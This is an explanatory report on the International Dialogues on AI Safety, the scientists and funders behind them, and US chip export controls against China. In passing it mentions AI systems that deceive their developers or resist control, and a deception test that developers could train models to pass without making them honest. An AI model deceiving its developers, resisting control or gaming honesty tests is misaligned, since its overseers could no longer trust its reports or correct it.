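# The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the US–China technology rivalry

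## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what was the United States restricting when they met?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which senior computer scientists and policy experts from China, North America and Europe discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. The participants use "extreme risks" to mean outcomes as serious as AI systems escaping human control or helping terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. After their discussions, they sign and publish a consensus statement with recommendations for governments and AI developers. The first meeting took place in October 2023 and the fifth in April 2026.

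Throughout those years, the US government was also using export controls to try to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Export controls are rules that forbid the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons, or require a license for it. So the scientists were asking the two governments to work together on the dangers of AI while the US was trying to hold back China's development of it.

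### The people and the meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and later a Nobel laureate, signed the statements from the second meeting onward.

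FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, worked with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation to organise the 2023 meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). A team inside FAR.AI grew into the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. In May 2025, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the forum had become independent, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board in a personal capacity. The forum is a US-registered non-profit led by Fynn Heide, who was the press contact for the first meeting.

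Diplomats would call these meetings track II talks, which are unofficial talks where people from rival countries speak for themselves and not for their governments. Track I talks are official and take place between government representatives, like the dialogue on AI that the United States and China began in September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*. Because track II participants don't represent their governments, they can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them, but they cannot promise that any government will act on what they sign.

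The organisers chose this form deliberately. On the day the first statement came out, Heide and two colleagues published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run such events that draws best practices from research on track II diplomacy and from comparable past events. Admirers of the series like to cite Pugwash, the conferences at which Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, as its precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash had decades to exert influence, though, and Noema is hardly a neutral judge of the comparison, since its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted one of the dialogues.

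A typical meeting starts with a day or so of private discussion among the scientists. The series' page, International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists sessions at the Venice meeting on early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, international governance, and verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about an AI system or its computing resources. The participants turn that discussion into a statement, sign it, and take it to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

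The five meetings so far are these:

- **Oxford, October 2023.** Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford; FAR.AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation; a shared account of the risks from advanced AI.
- **Beijing, 10–11 March 2024.** The Aman Summer Palace hotel; the Safe AI Forum; "red lines" that AI development should never cross.
- **Venice, 5–8 September 2024.** The Casa dei Tre Oci; the Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute; AI safety as a global public good, and preparation for emergencies.
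- **Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025.** The Safe AI Forum with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; AI systems that deceive their developers and resist control.
- **London, 17–19 April 2026.** The Royal Society; the Safe AI Forum with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; cyberattacks and biological misuse by people or groups with AI's help.

Some press reports wrongly place the first meeting at Bletchley Park, which hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a different event with a similar name and nearly the same date. The series' page dates the first dialogue to 31 October, but that is when the statement came out. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release of that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), puts the meeting "earlier this month".

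The organisers held the fifth meeting they had promised for early 2026. The dates and place come from Tsinghua's Chinese-language report, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title concerns preventing wide harm from AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua University's English account, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), lists the same four founders and five meetings. The London meeting addressed the threat from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, whereas earlier meetings had focused mostly on what advanced AI systems might do by themselves. The United States and China can both oppose such attackers without accusing each other.

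### How close to government are the participants?

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, and more than thirty signed the one from Shanghai. Not all of the newcomers were professors. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which the US government later placed under export restrictions, signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and again in Shanghai. A senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed in Venice. The Shanghai signatories included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. These people may well speak for themselves at the dialogues, but the other participants are likely to keep their employers in mind.

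The Chinese side is the more interesting case, because some of its regular members have unusually good access to government. The fullest account comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its subject is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Four people whom the paper singles out for their part in building the association have each signed at least three of the first four dialogue statements:

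- Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping for scientific work, and runs the Tsinghua institute whose undergraduate programme feeds China's leading AI start-ups.
- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside. Xue also chaired the advisory body that published a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control.
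- Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and now leads a Tsinghua centre with long-standing talks of its own with American think tanks.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps to shape AI governance policy and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and that university presidents there are generally Communist Party officials. It is therefore harder to tell whether a Chinese participant is speaking as a private scientist or for the government than it is with Bengio or Russell. The dialogues are also more useful than their unofficial status suggests, because what Xue or Fu hears in Venice has a fair chance of reaching a decision-maker in Beijing.

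This kind of access does not give control over policy. The association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test AI models at home, and its exact relation to the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought that officials probably supported it mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership cared most about economic growth through AI. They did see signs of influence in a speech by Xi. Guest, one of the three writers, had earlier written the organisers' guide with Heide, so this unflattering assessment comes partly from someone fairly close to the series.

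FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy. Zhang is a founder of the series and FAR.AI was its first home, so this is not independent evidence of the dialogues' effect on governments. According to the organisers, the scientists met senior Chinese officials at both meetings in China, and met policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson in Venice. But the organisers' accounts of the first four meetings name no serving American official, although American rules were changing fastest.

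### What the United States restricted, and why chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread it over thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for weeks. The speed of training depends largely on how many operations each chip performs per second, how quickly it can fetch data from memory, and how quickly the chips can pass results to one another. A country that cannot buy or make good chips can still train models by using more chips, electricity and time, or cleverer methods, but it pays more for the same result. Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, which are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, but they cannot stop the spread of ideas in published papers.

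The first broad controls came a year before the first dialogue. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces most US export controls, issued rules that it described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China high-performance chips, or computers that contained them, and to supply Chinese supercomputers. The rules also covered certain chips made outside the United States, and they restricted manufacturing equipment to keep China from making the chips itself.

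The bureau began requiring licences to supply factories in China that made logic chips with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", while the bureau would judge those for plants owned by multinationals case by case. Americans, wherever they worked, also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories develop or produce chips.

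The package also included a less noticed policy on inspections. US officials check on site that foreign buyers are using controlled goods as promised, which requires the host government's cooperation. Under the new policy, if that government's failure to act prevented a check from going ahead within 60 days, the company would go on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days it could move to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. When the scientists in Venice later asked for research into verification between states, the US and Chinese governments were already at odds over whether American officials could inspect sites in China.

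The stated purpose was military. The bureau argued that China used advanced computing to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to surveil its own citizens. A summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), shows that AI was part of the reasoning from the start, because the bureau named AI applications among the ways such chips improve data analysis. The controls also had a broader aim. National security adviser Jake Sullivan had said three weeks earlier that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and the bureau repeated the phrase in its public briefing on the rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

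Of these two aims, denying chips to the Chinese military could in principle leave civilian research alone, though in practice the same chip serves both. Keeping the largest possible lead means treating Chinese progress in AI as the problem, whoever makes it, which makes it harder to keep safety work outside the rivalry.

### The controls from 2023 to 2026

The 2022 rules covered chips only if they were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the links and sold the modified versions in China. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a package that it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new test was based on computing power alone, as the National Association of Manufacturers explained to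 its members in *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, so it covered a wider range of chips. The bureau also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

The bureau next extended its controls to memory, in a package announced on 2 December 2024 in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's claim that "no administration has been tougher" on China's military modernisation through export controls.

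The direction of US restrictions had been steady until 2025. That January, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into tiers with different access to American chips and placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever has them can run the model.) In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

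Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip followed a similar course that year. Nvidia had designed the chip, which had modest computing power but fast memory, for sale in China under the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there, which in effect stopped sales. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and replaced the presumption of denial for the H200, a much stronger chip, with case-by-case review under conditions. A supporter of strict controls could fairly ask what the earlier sacrifice had been for. A defender of the change could answer that Chinese buyers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from a domestic rival.

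On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Washington had built to keep chips from China, to make an American company, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. The models came back on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

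China responded mainly by restricting exports of materials. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reported that, after the December 2024 package, China announced a ban in principle on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter reviews for graphite. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many other products. In October it announced far wider rare-earth controls, but suspended them for a year after Xi and President Trump met.

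### The two calendars

| Date | Dialogues | Controls and related policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | | First broad US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Oxford; statement published on 31 October | US update of 17 October widens the range of chips |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | |
| December 2024 | | US package on equipment and memory; China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
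| January–May 2025 | | US issues the diffusion rule and drops it; H20 sales stop; China starts licensing rare earths |
| July 2025 | Shanghai, 22–25 July | US lets H20 sales resume; US AI Action Plan, 23 July |
| January 2026 | | US allows limited H200 sales |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | |
| June 2026 | | US uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models |

Two of these coincidences could suggest a connection between the dialogues and US policy. The October 2023 update came exactly two weeks before the Oxford statement. However, the participants had met earlier that month, so they may have agreed their text before they saw the new rules. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan on the second day of the Shanghai meeting. The plan aimed to win a race for AI dominance and called for tighter enforcement of chip controls.

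The dialogues and the US restrictions do not appear to have been timed in response to each other. The organisers released the Oxford statement ahead of the British summit, and the Shanghai signing took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, according to the newsletter *Special Edition* on that conference. The Commerce Department acted when it did mainly because of the chips Nvidia was selling. The dialogues continued as the United States tightened and loosened its restrictions, and the Chinese scientists kept attending.

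## How did the organisers try to keep the talks apart from the rivalry?

The fullest public account of the organisers' approach is the guide that Fynn Heide wrote with Oliver Guest and Michael Aird. Guest and colleagues wrote for anyone who might run such a dialogue, but they had in mind a type that closely resembled the one Heide was already helping to run. Most participants would be technical people from American and Chinese institutions, none would speak for a government, and they would discuss catastrophes caused by AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

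The guide was based on limited evidence, as its authors admitted. There was little research on AI safety dialogues, so they relied on three comparable events, on track II handbooks mainly about violent conflict, and on their own knowledge of the field. They drew most heavily on the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

### The advice and the reasons for it

Guest and colleagues wanted participants to investigate a problem together instead of bargaining over it. People working on a shared question can change their minds more freely than negotiators, who concede only in return for something. The guide recommended technical discussion because technical questions more often have a right answer, and because answering them together builds habits that help when participants turn to policy.

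Facilitators were to look for agreement before disagreement and to point out misunderstandings. Peter Jones, who has run many track II talks, once worked with two groups that each thought their own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by explaining this to them. Language can also cause misunderstandings, as with the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The guide therefore suggested using translators who know the subject, and shared glossaries like one that seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists in nuclear security.

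The advice on funding came from a mistake Pugwash made. Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist whom many Americans thought biased towards communism, paid for many of the early conferences. Guest and colleagues concluded from the historical research that this funding had probably damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States. President Johnson's administration avoided the conferences because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. The guide advised organisers of AI dialogues to take money from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the countries taking part. It also advised them to invite people who disagree about the other country, so that nobody can dismiss the whole group as doves. These steps would not guarantee a reputation for neutrality, since other critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist.

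Participants from third countries would make it harder to see a meeting as a contest between two powers. But of the ten countries that published the most AI research, all except the US, China and India were clearly American allies, so inviting the best third-country experts could leave the Chinese outnumbered. People speak more freely in a place that neither side controls, and the guide named Singapore and Switzerland as possible venues.

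Guest and colleagues recommended the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule lets people speak candidly and keeps a good proposal from being dismissed because of who made it. They were less sure about hiding who attended. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending but deprives participants of public credit, so Guest and colleagues suggested naming only some of them. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, invited journalists and thought their presence made the conference's recommendations more legitimate.

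The guide also discouraged much discussion of military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and submarine detection, because national security encourages people to see one side's gain as the other's loss, whereas an accident could hurt everyone. The writers had repeatedly seen people react to warnings about powerful AI by wanting their own group to build it sooner. The guide warned that officials might suspect participants of conducting foreign policy without permission. It advised facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and to keep the conversation on AI rather than relations between the countries. Guest and colleagues also worried about capabilities diffusion, the spread of knowledge about how to build more powerful AI.

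### What happened in practice

The organisers have not used either of the suggested neutral countries. Three of the five meetings took place in countries allied to the United States and two in China, which provides some balance. Meeting in China also let the scientists present their statements to senior Chinese officials, which they apparently never got to do with American officials. The scientists may have stayed on the subject of AI throughout, but asking one of the two governments to support an international agreement comes close to what the guide told organisers to avoid.

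The organisers handled confidentiality much as the guide suggested. The page of the International Dialogues on AI Safety names the signatories of the first four statements and describes the discussions without attributing remarks to anyone. It reports that Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposed red lines, but does not name the officials. This arrangement brings the dialogues publicity, because famous scientists attract reporters, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how significant the officials' enthusiasm was.

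The guide's distinction between private and official participants was harder to apply to the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues had expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to government, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they described as both a quasi-government organisation and a leading AI developer. Current or former leaders of the academy signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The guide also called for people who could influence important institutions. Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs, fits that description, but an American sceptic might reasonably struggle to see a retired senior diplomat as a private citizen. Company staff raise a similar difficulty on both sides. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun,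 signed in Shanghai. Both work for firms that compete with American ones.

The third-country participants included officials and academics from Singapore, a Canadian contingent around Bengio, and the German chair of a European standards committee. No signatory of the first four statements listed an Indian institution. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the two organisers, Heide and Adam Gleave. They form a stable core, which the guide describes as useful for building trust, while many other participants are new each time. Contact also continues between meetings. Tsinghua University reported that Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college in Beijing in March 2026.

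### Who pays for the dialogues

Public grant records show about $2.7 million for the Safe AI Forum and the dialogues. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, gave $580,000 to the forum and $500,000 to the dialogues in 2024, according to the grants list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends where his money should go. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, reports two grants totalling $1,167,513, both recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

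None of these donors is a government, and none is Chinese. None has Eaton's reputation for favouring the rival power, so the organisers seem to have avoided the Pugwash mistake. Critics could still object to Moskovitz's money, because he has given large sums to Democratic campaigns and the guide had warned against money with party associations.

Some of Tallinn's other grants are more awkward for a series trying to stay out of the rivalry. In 2024 Tallinn gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that writes the chip controls. The centre's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the Shanghai statement the following year. Tallinn also funded several groups to develop "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. Research relevant to the bureau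 need not favour stricter controls, and a donor can sincerely support both cooperation and export policy. But a suspicious reader in Beijing would find both the dialogues and work on American export policy in Tallinn's list of grants.

### What the statements contain

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention export controls, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. The table shows how close the scientists came to the subject.

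| Statement | Computing power and chips | Competition and trade | Weapons and military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Governments should monitor large data centres | Governments should "rein in reckless competition" | Terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Beijing, 2024 | Governments should register training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability | Access to global markets should depend on meeting common standards | Red lines on help with weapons of mass destruction and on autonomous cyberattacks |
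| Venice, 2024 | Mechanisms on AI chips could help with verification | States should keep safety work distinct from "broader geostrategic competition" | Only "malicious use" in general |
| Shanghai, 2025 (summary) | Nothing | An international body should coordinate standards and verification of red lines | Nothing |
| London, 2026 | Nothing | The US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate | Cyber and biological attacks by people outside government |

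The Venice statement took its title from the phrase "global public good", which was already in the Oxford text published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. Published research on how to keep an AI system under control fits this description fairly well, and the Oxford signatories wanted countries to share advances in safety widely. An advanced chip, by contrast, can serve only so many users, and governments can block its sale. This difference helps explain why the scientists thought countries could cooperate on safety while the chip dispute continued.

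The Oxford signatories did not explain which competition they considered reckless. A Chinese reader could apply the words to American efforts to stay ahead, an American reader to Chinese efforts to catch up, and either to companies that release systems too early. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, is similarly ambiguous. Its signatories wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading, but they also wanted AI's benefits to be widely shared. An American official could cite the first aim to defend chip controls, and a Chinese official could cite the second to oppose them.

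They also opened with the Cold War, when, they wrote, coordination between scientists and governments helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe. That history supports their case in a way they did not spell out. Throughout the years when Moscow and Washington were negotiating arms treaties, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Evidently, rivals can cooperate on a shared danger while one denies technology to the other. However, the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so those restrictions did not determine whether it could have the technology under negotiation. Chip controls are aimed much more directly at China's ability to build advanced AI.

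IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains the clearest attempt to separate the talks from the rivalry. The scientists in Venice asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, apart from the competition over AI capabilities, but did not ask anyone to end that competition. They mentioned chips only as one place to put devices for checking compliance with an agreement, and did not discuss which countries should be allowed to buy the chips.

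Military use is the other large gap. None of the four full texts recommends how armed forces should use AI. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks came nearest. Under it, no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself, and governments were not exempt. By the London meeting the scientists were concentrating on attackers outside government, although the 2023 guide had listed cyberattacks among the military subjects to treat with caution. They warned that criminals and terrorists could soon have abilities that only states used to possess, but they did not ask states to give those abilities up.

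That choice made it easier for both countries to support the London statement, but even the attackers were hard to define. The English footnote counts individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" as non-state actors. The footnote in the official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua University published above the English original, defines them as people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's instructions would fall under the English definition but probably not the Chinese one. The difference matters, whether or not the drafters intended it, because Washington and Beijing have accused each other of hacking for years.

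The London recommendations would also burden companies in both countries. The signatories thought it especially important to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so they would bear much of the burden of these delays. American companies, whose strongest models are mostly closed, would have to check the identities of people who wanted to use the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

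### Did the organisers choose the right subject?

Participants' public remarks were mostly as careful as their statements. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Bengio argued that "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate", without discussing what divides them. Reporters were blunter. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* described the Beijing statement as a call for China and the West to work together. Countries can also compete to host safety work, and Yao showed some national, or at least local, ambition in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He predicted that Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety.

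*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries might already agree. Saad Siddiqui, a Safe AI Forum researcher who signed the dialogues' statements in Venice and Shanghai, co-wrote it. He and his colleagues compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from China and the United States and found common ground on topics including reliability and transparency, meaning whether people can understand how a system reaches its results.

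The dialogues focused mostly on loss of human control, though starting with reliability could have brought quicker agreement. Guest and colleagues had admitted that arguments about the risks of AI can sometimes seem speculative, but the Chinese participants signed the dialogues' statements anyway. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee included AI escaping human control among the future risks in its safety framework.

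The organisers avoided chips, the hardest subject between the two governments, and a critic could argue that this makes the agreement less impressive. People could sign the statement while holding opposite views on chip policy, which affects China's AI developers more than any other policy. Guest and colleagues had argued that participants who tried to discuss every harm from AI would have time to treat each one only superficially, and that Americans and Chinese would probably achieve more on safety if they set aside their wider disagreements. They called this a difficult trade-off because the wider questions matter too. Even without settling those questions, a published statement could show each country that experts in the other were worried, which might weaken the excuse that safety measures are pointless because the rival will never adopt any.

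This is a good argument for the early meetings, when participants still had to learn whether they agreed about the dangers. Professors could not have lifted export controls, and arguing about them might have ended the series. But the argument gets weaker as the proposals become more practical. A government that registers large training runs has to know who has enough chips for them, and two governments that put verification devices on chips must first agree on who makes and controls the devices. The Safe AI Forum already works on related questions outside the dialogues. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for applicants seeking to do research with the forum's staff, lists projects on monitoring computing power and on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI.

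## What may American and Chinese scientists share, and does safety research help a rival?

American scientists do not need an export licence to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese colleagues or to sign a statement with them. The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on most commercial exports, apply to goods, software and "technology" (the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product), so they do not cover an opinion about red lines. The rules begin to matter when scientists tell each other how to build or test something, which is also when hawks in Washington would start to worry about helping China.

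### What the export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts some conversations as exports. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing it to a Chinese researcher on a visa at Berkeley therefore counts as an export to China. US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. No dialogue has taken place in the United States, but an American who takes controlled technology to a meeting abroad makes an ordinary export.

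These rules do not apply to published information, so most academic work is exempt. The US regulation *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) counts information as published if the public can get it and pass it on freely, whether from a library, a website or an open conference. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a scientist sends to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer, hoping to publish it. The dialogues are closed meetings, so presenting new work there would not in itself count as publishing it.

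The regulations also exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The exclusion does not cover what goes into a project, so controlled software that a company lends a university for an experiment stays controlled. Researchers also lose the exclusion for any result they decide to restrict.

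This last condition is awkward for AI safety, because careful researchers sometimes hold back results that others could misuse. An American who shows a dangerous finding only to a few trusted colleagues, including a Chinese one, may need an export licence, but generally wouldn't need one to post it publicly online.

The exemption for technical standards is narrower. Under BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, people may share technology while working on a standard they intend to publish, but only if the technology is not on the government's control list, is listed solely for anti-terrorism reasons, or falls into a few categories such as cryptography. A standard can be any set of rules or guidelines for repeated use, so a common method of testing AI models could qualify. BIS wrote this version in July 2024. Before that, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related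 Activities"*, people doing open standards work were unsure whether a technical conversation could break the rules if someone from a listed organisation took part.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) confirms that American companies may still deal with organisations on the Entity List, though the bureau considers every such transaction a "red flag" and advises caution. Each entry specifies which items companies need a licence to send. Companies may do joint research with a listed university if the work stays within fundamental research. The restrictions also apply to the university's employees, but not to its students. Treasury sanctions are a separate and harsher system, under which Americans generally may not deal with the people named at all.

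The Commerce Department has added two institutions whose leaders had already signed dialogue statements to its export-restriction list. It added Zhipu AI and nine related companies on 16 January 2025. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gave the grounds that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, and officials deny applications by default. Zhipu's chief executive had signed a dialogue statement in Beijing ten months earlier, and its chief scientist had signed one in Venice.

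In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose current or former leaders had signed the first three statements, to the Entity List. The department's stated reasons were that the academy and a company listed with it had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes (Federal Register, 2025). The academy called the listing a "mistake" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*) and said that its research was public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

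The academy's answer does not settle the matter, since an institute can publish its research, attend safety dialogues and still work for the military. A hawk would see the listings as a reason to be wary of the dialogues. A supporter could reply that laboratories with military ties may build some of the most dangerous systems, so their leaders especially should hear about the risks.

### One conversation under three rules

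Suppose an American professor meets a Chinese researcher in London. The researcher's institute is on the US Entity List, and its entry, like Zhipu's, requires a licence for everything the export regulations cover.

They start with a test for deception that the professor has already published. It gives an AI model a reason to lie, then compares what the model tells its user with what it does. The paper and the code are online, so the exclusion for published information applies, and the professor can go through them line by line. The institute's listing doesn't change this, because it restricts only items that the regulations cover.

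Then the professor offers to share unpublished code for a better version of the test. If the code came from university research and the professor is free to publish it and plans to, the fundamental research exclusion applies and no licence is necessary. But if the professor has decided to keep the code private because developers could use it to train models to pass the test without making them honest, the regulations cover it, and the professor needs a licence that the government will probably refuse. If the colleague were from an unlisted Chinese university, the need for a licence would depend on the code, and ordinary research software often doesn't need one.

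Finally, they discuss whether a chip could keep a tamper-proof record of how people use it. They can talk about published designs. Unpublished details of how to develop or make an advanced AI chip are on the control list, so the professor would need a licence to send them to China, regardless of who employed the recipient. The standards exemption would not help, because the government controls this technology for reasons other than terrorism. The control list entry on chip technology even denies exporters a licence exception that they can often use for American allies, according to the part printed in the Federal Register issue that announced Zhipu's listing.

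### Institutions that go further than the law

Few scientists know these distinctions, and their organisations often prefer to take no risks. In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Later that month the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American-based professional society and one of the main publishers in computer science, told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers. Chinese scientists protested, and a professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the ban in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

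IEEE had not needed to impose the ban, because since 2016 the regulations had exempted manuscripts that authors send to foreign reviewers. The government was also less strict than IEEE about some technical work with Huawei. That same May it issued a temporary licence for certain standards-related activities, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). But violating the regulations can bring criminal penalties, while turning away a few reviewers does a publisher little harm, so IEEE understandably imposed the ban before asking whether it had to.

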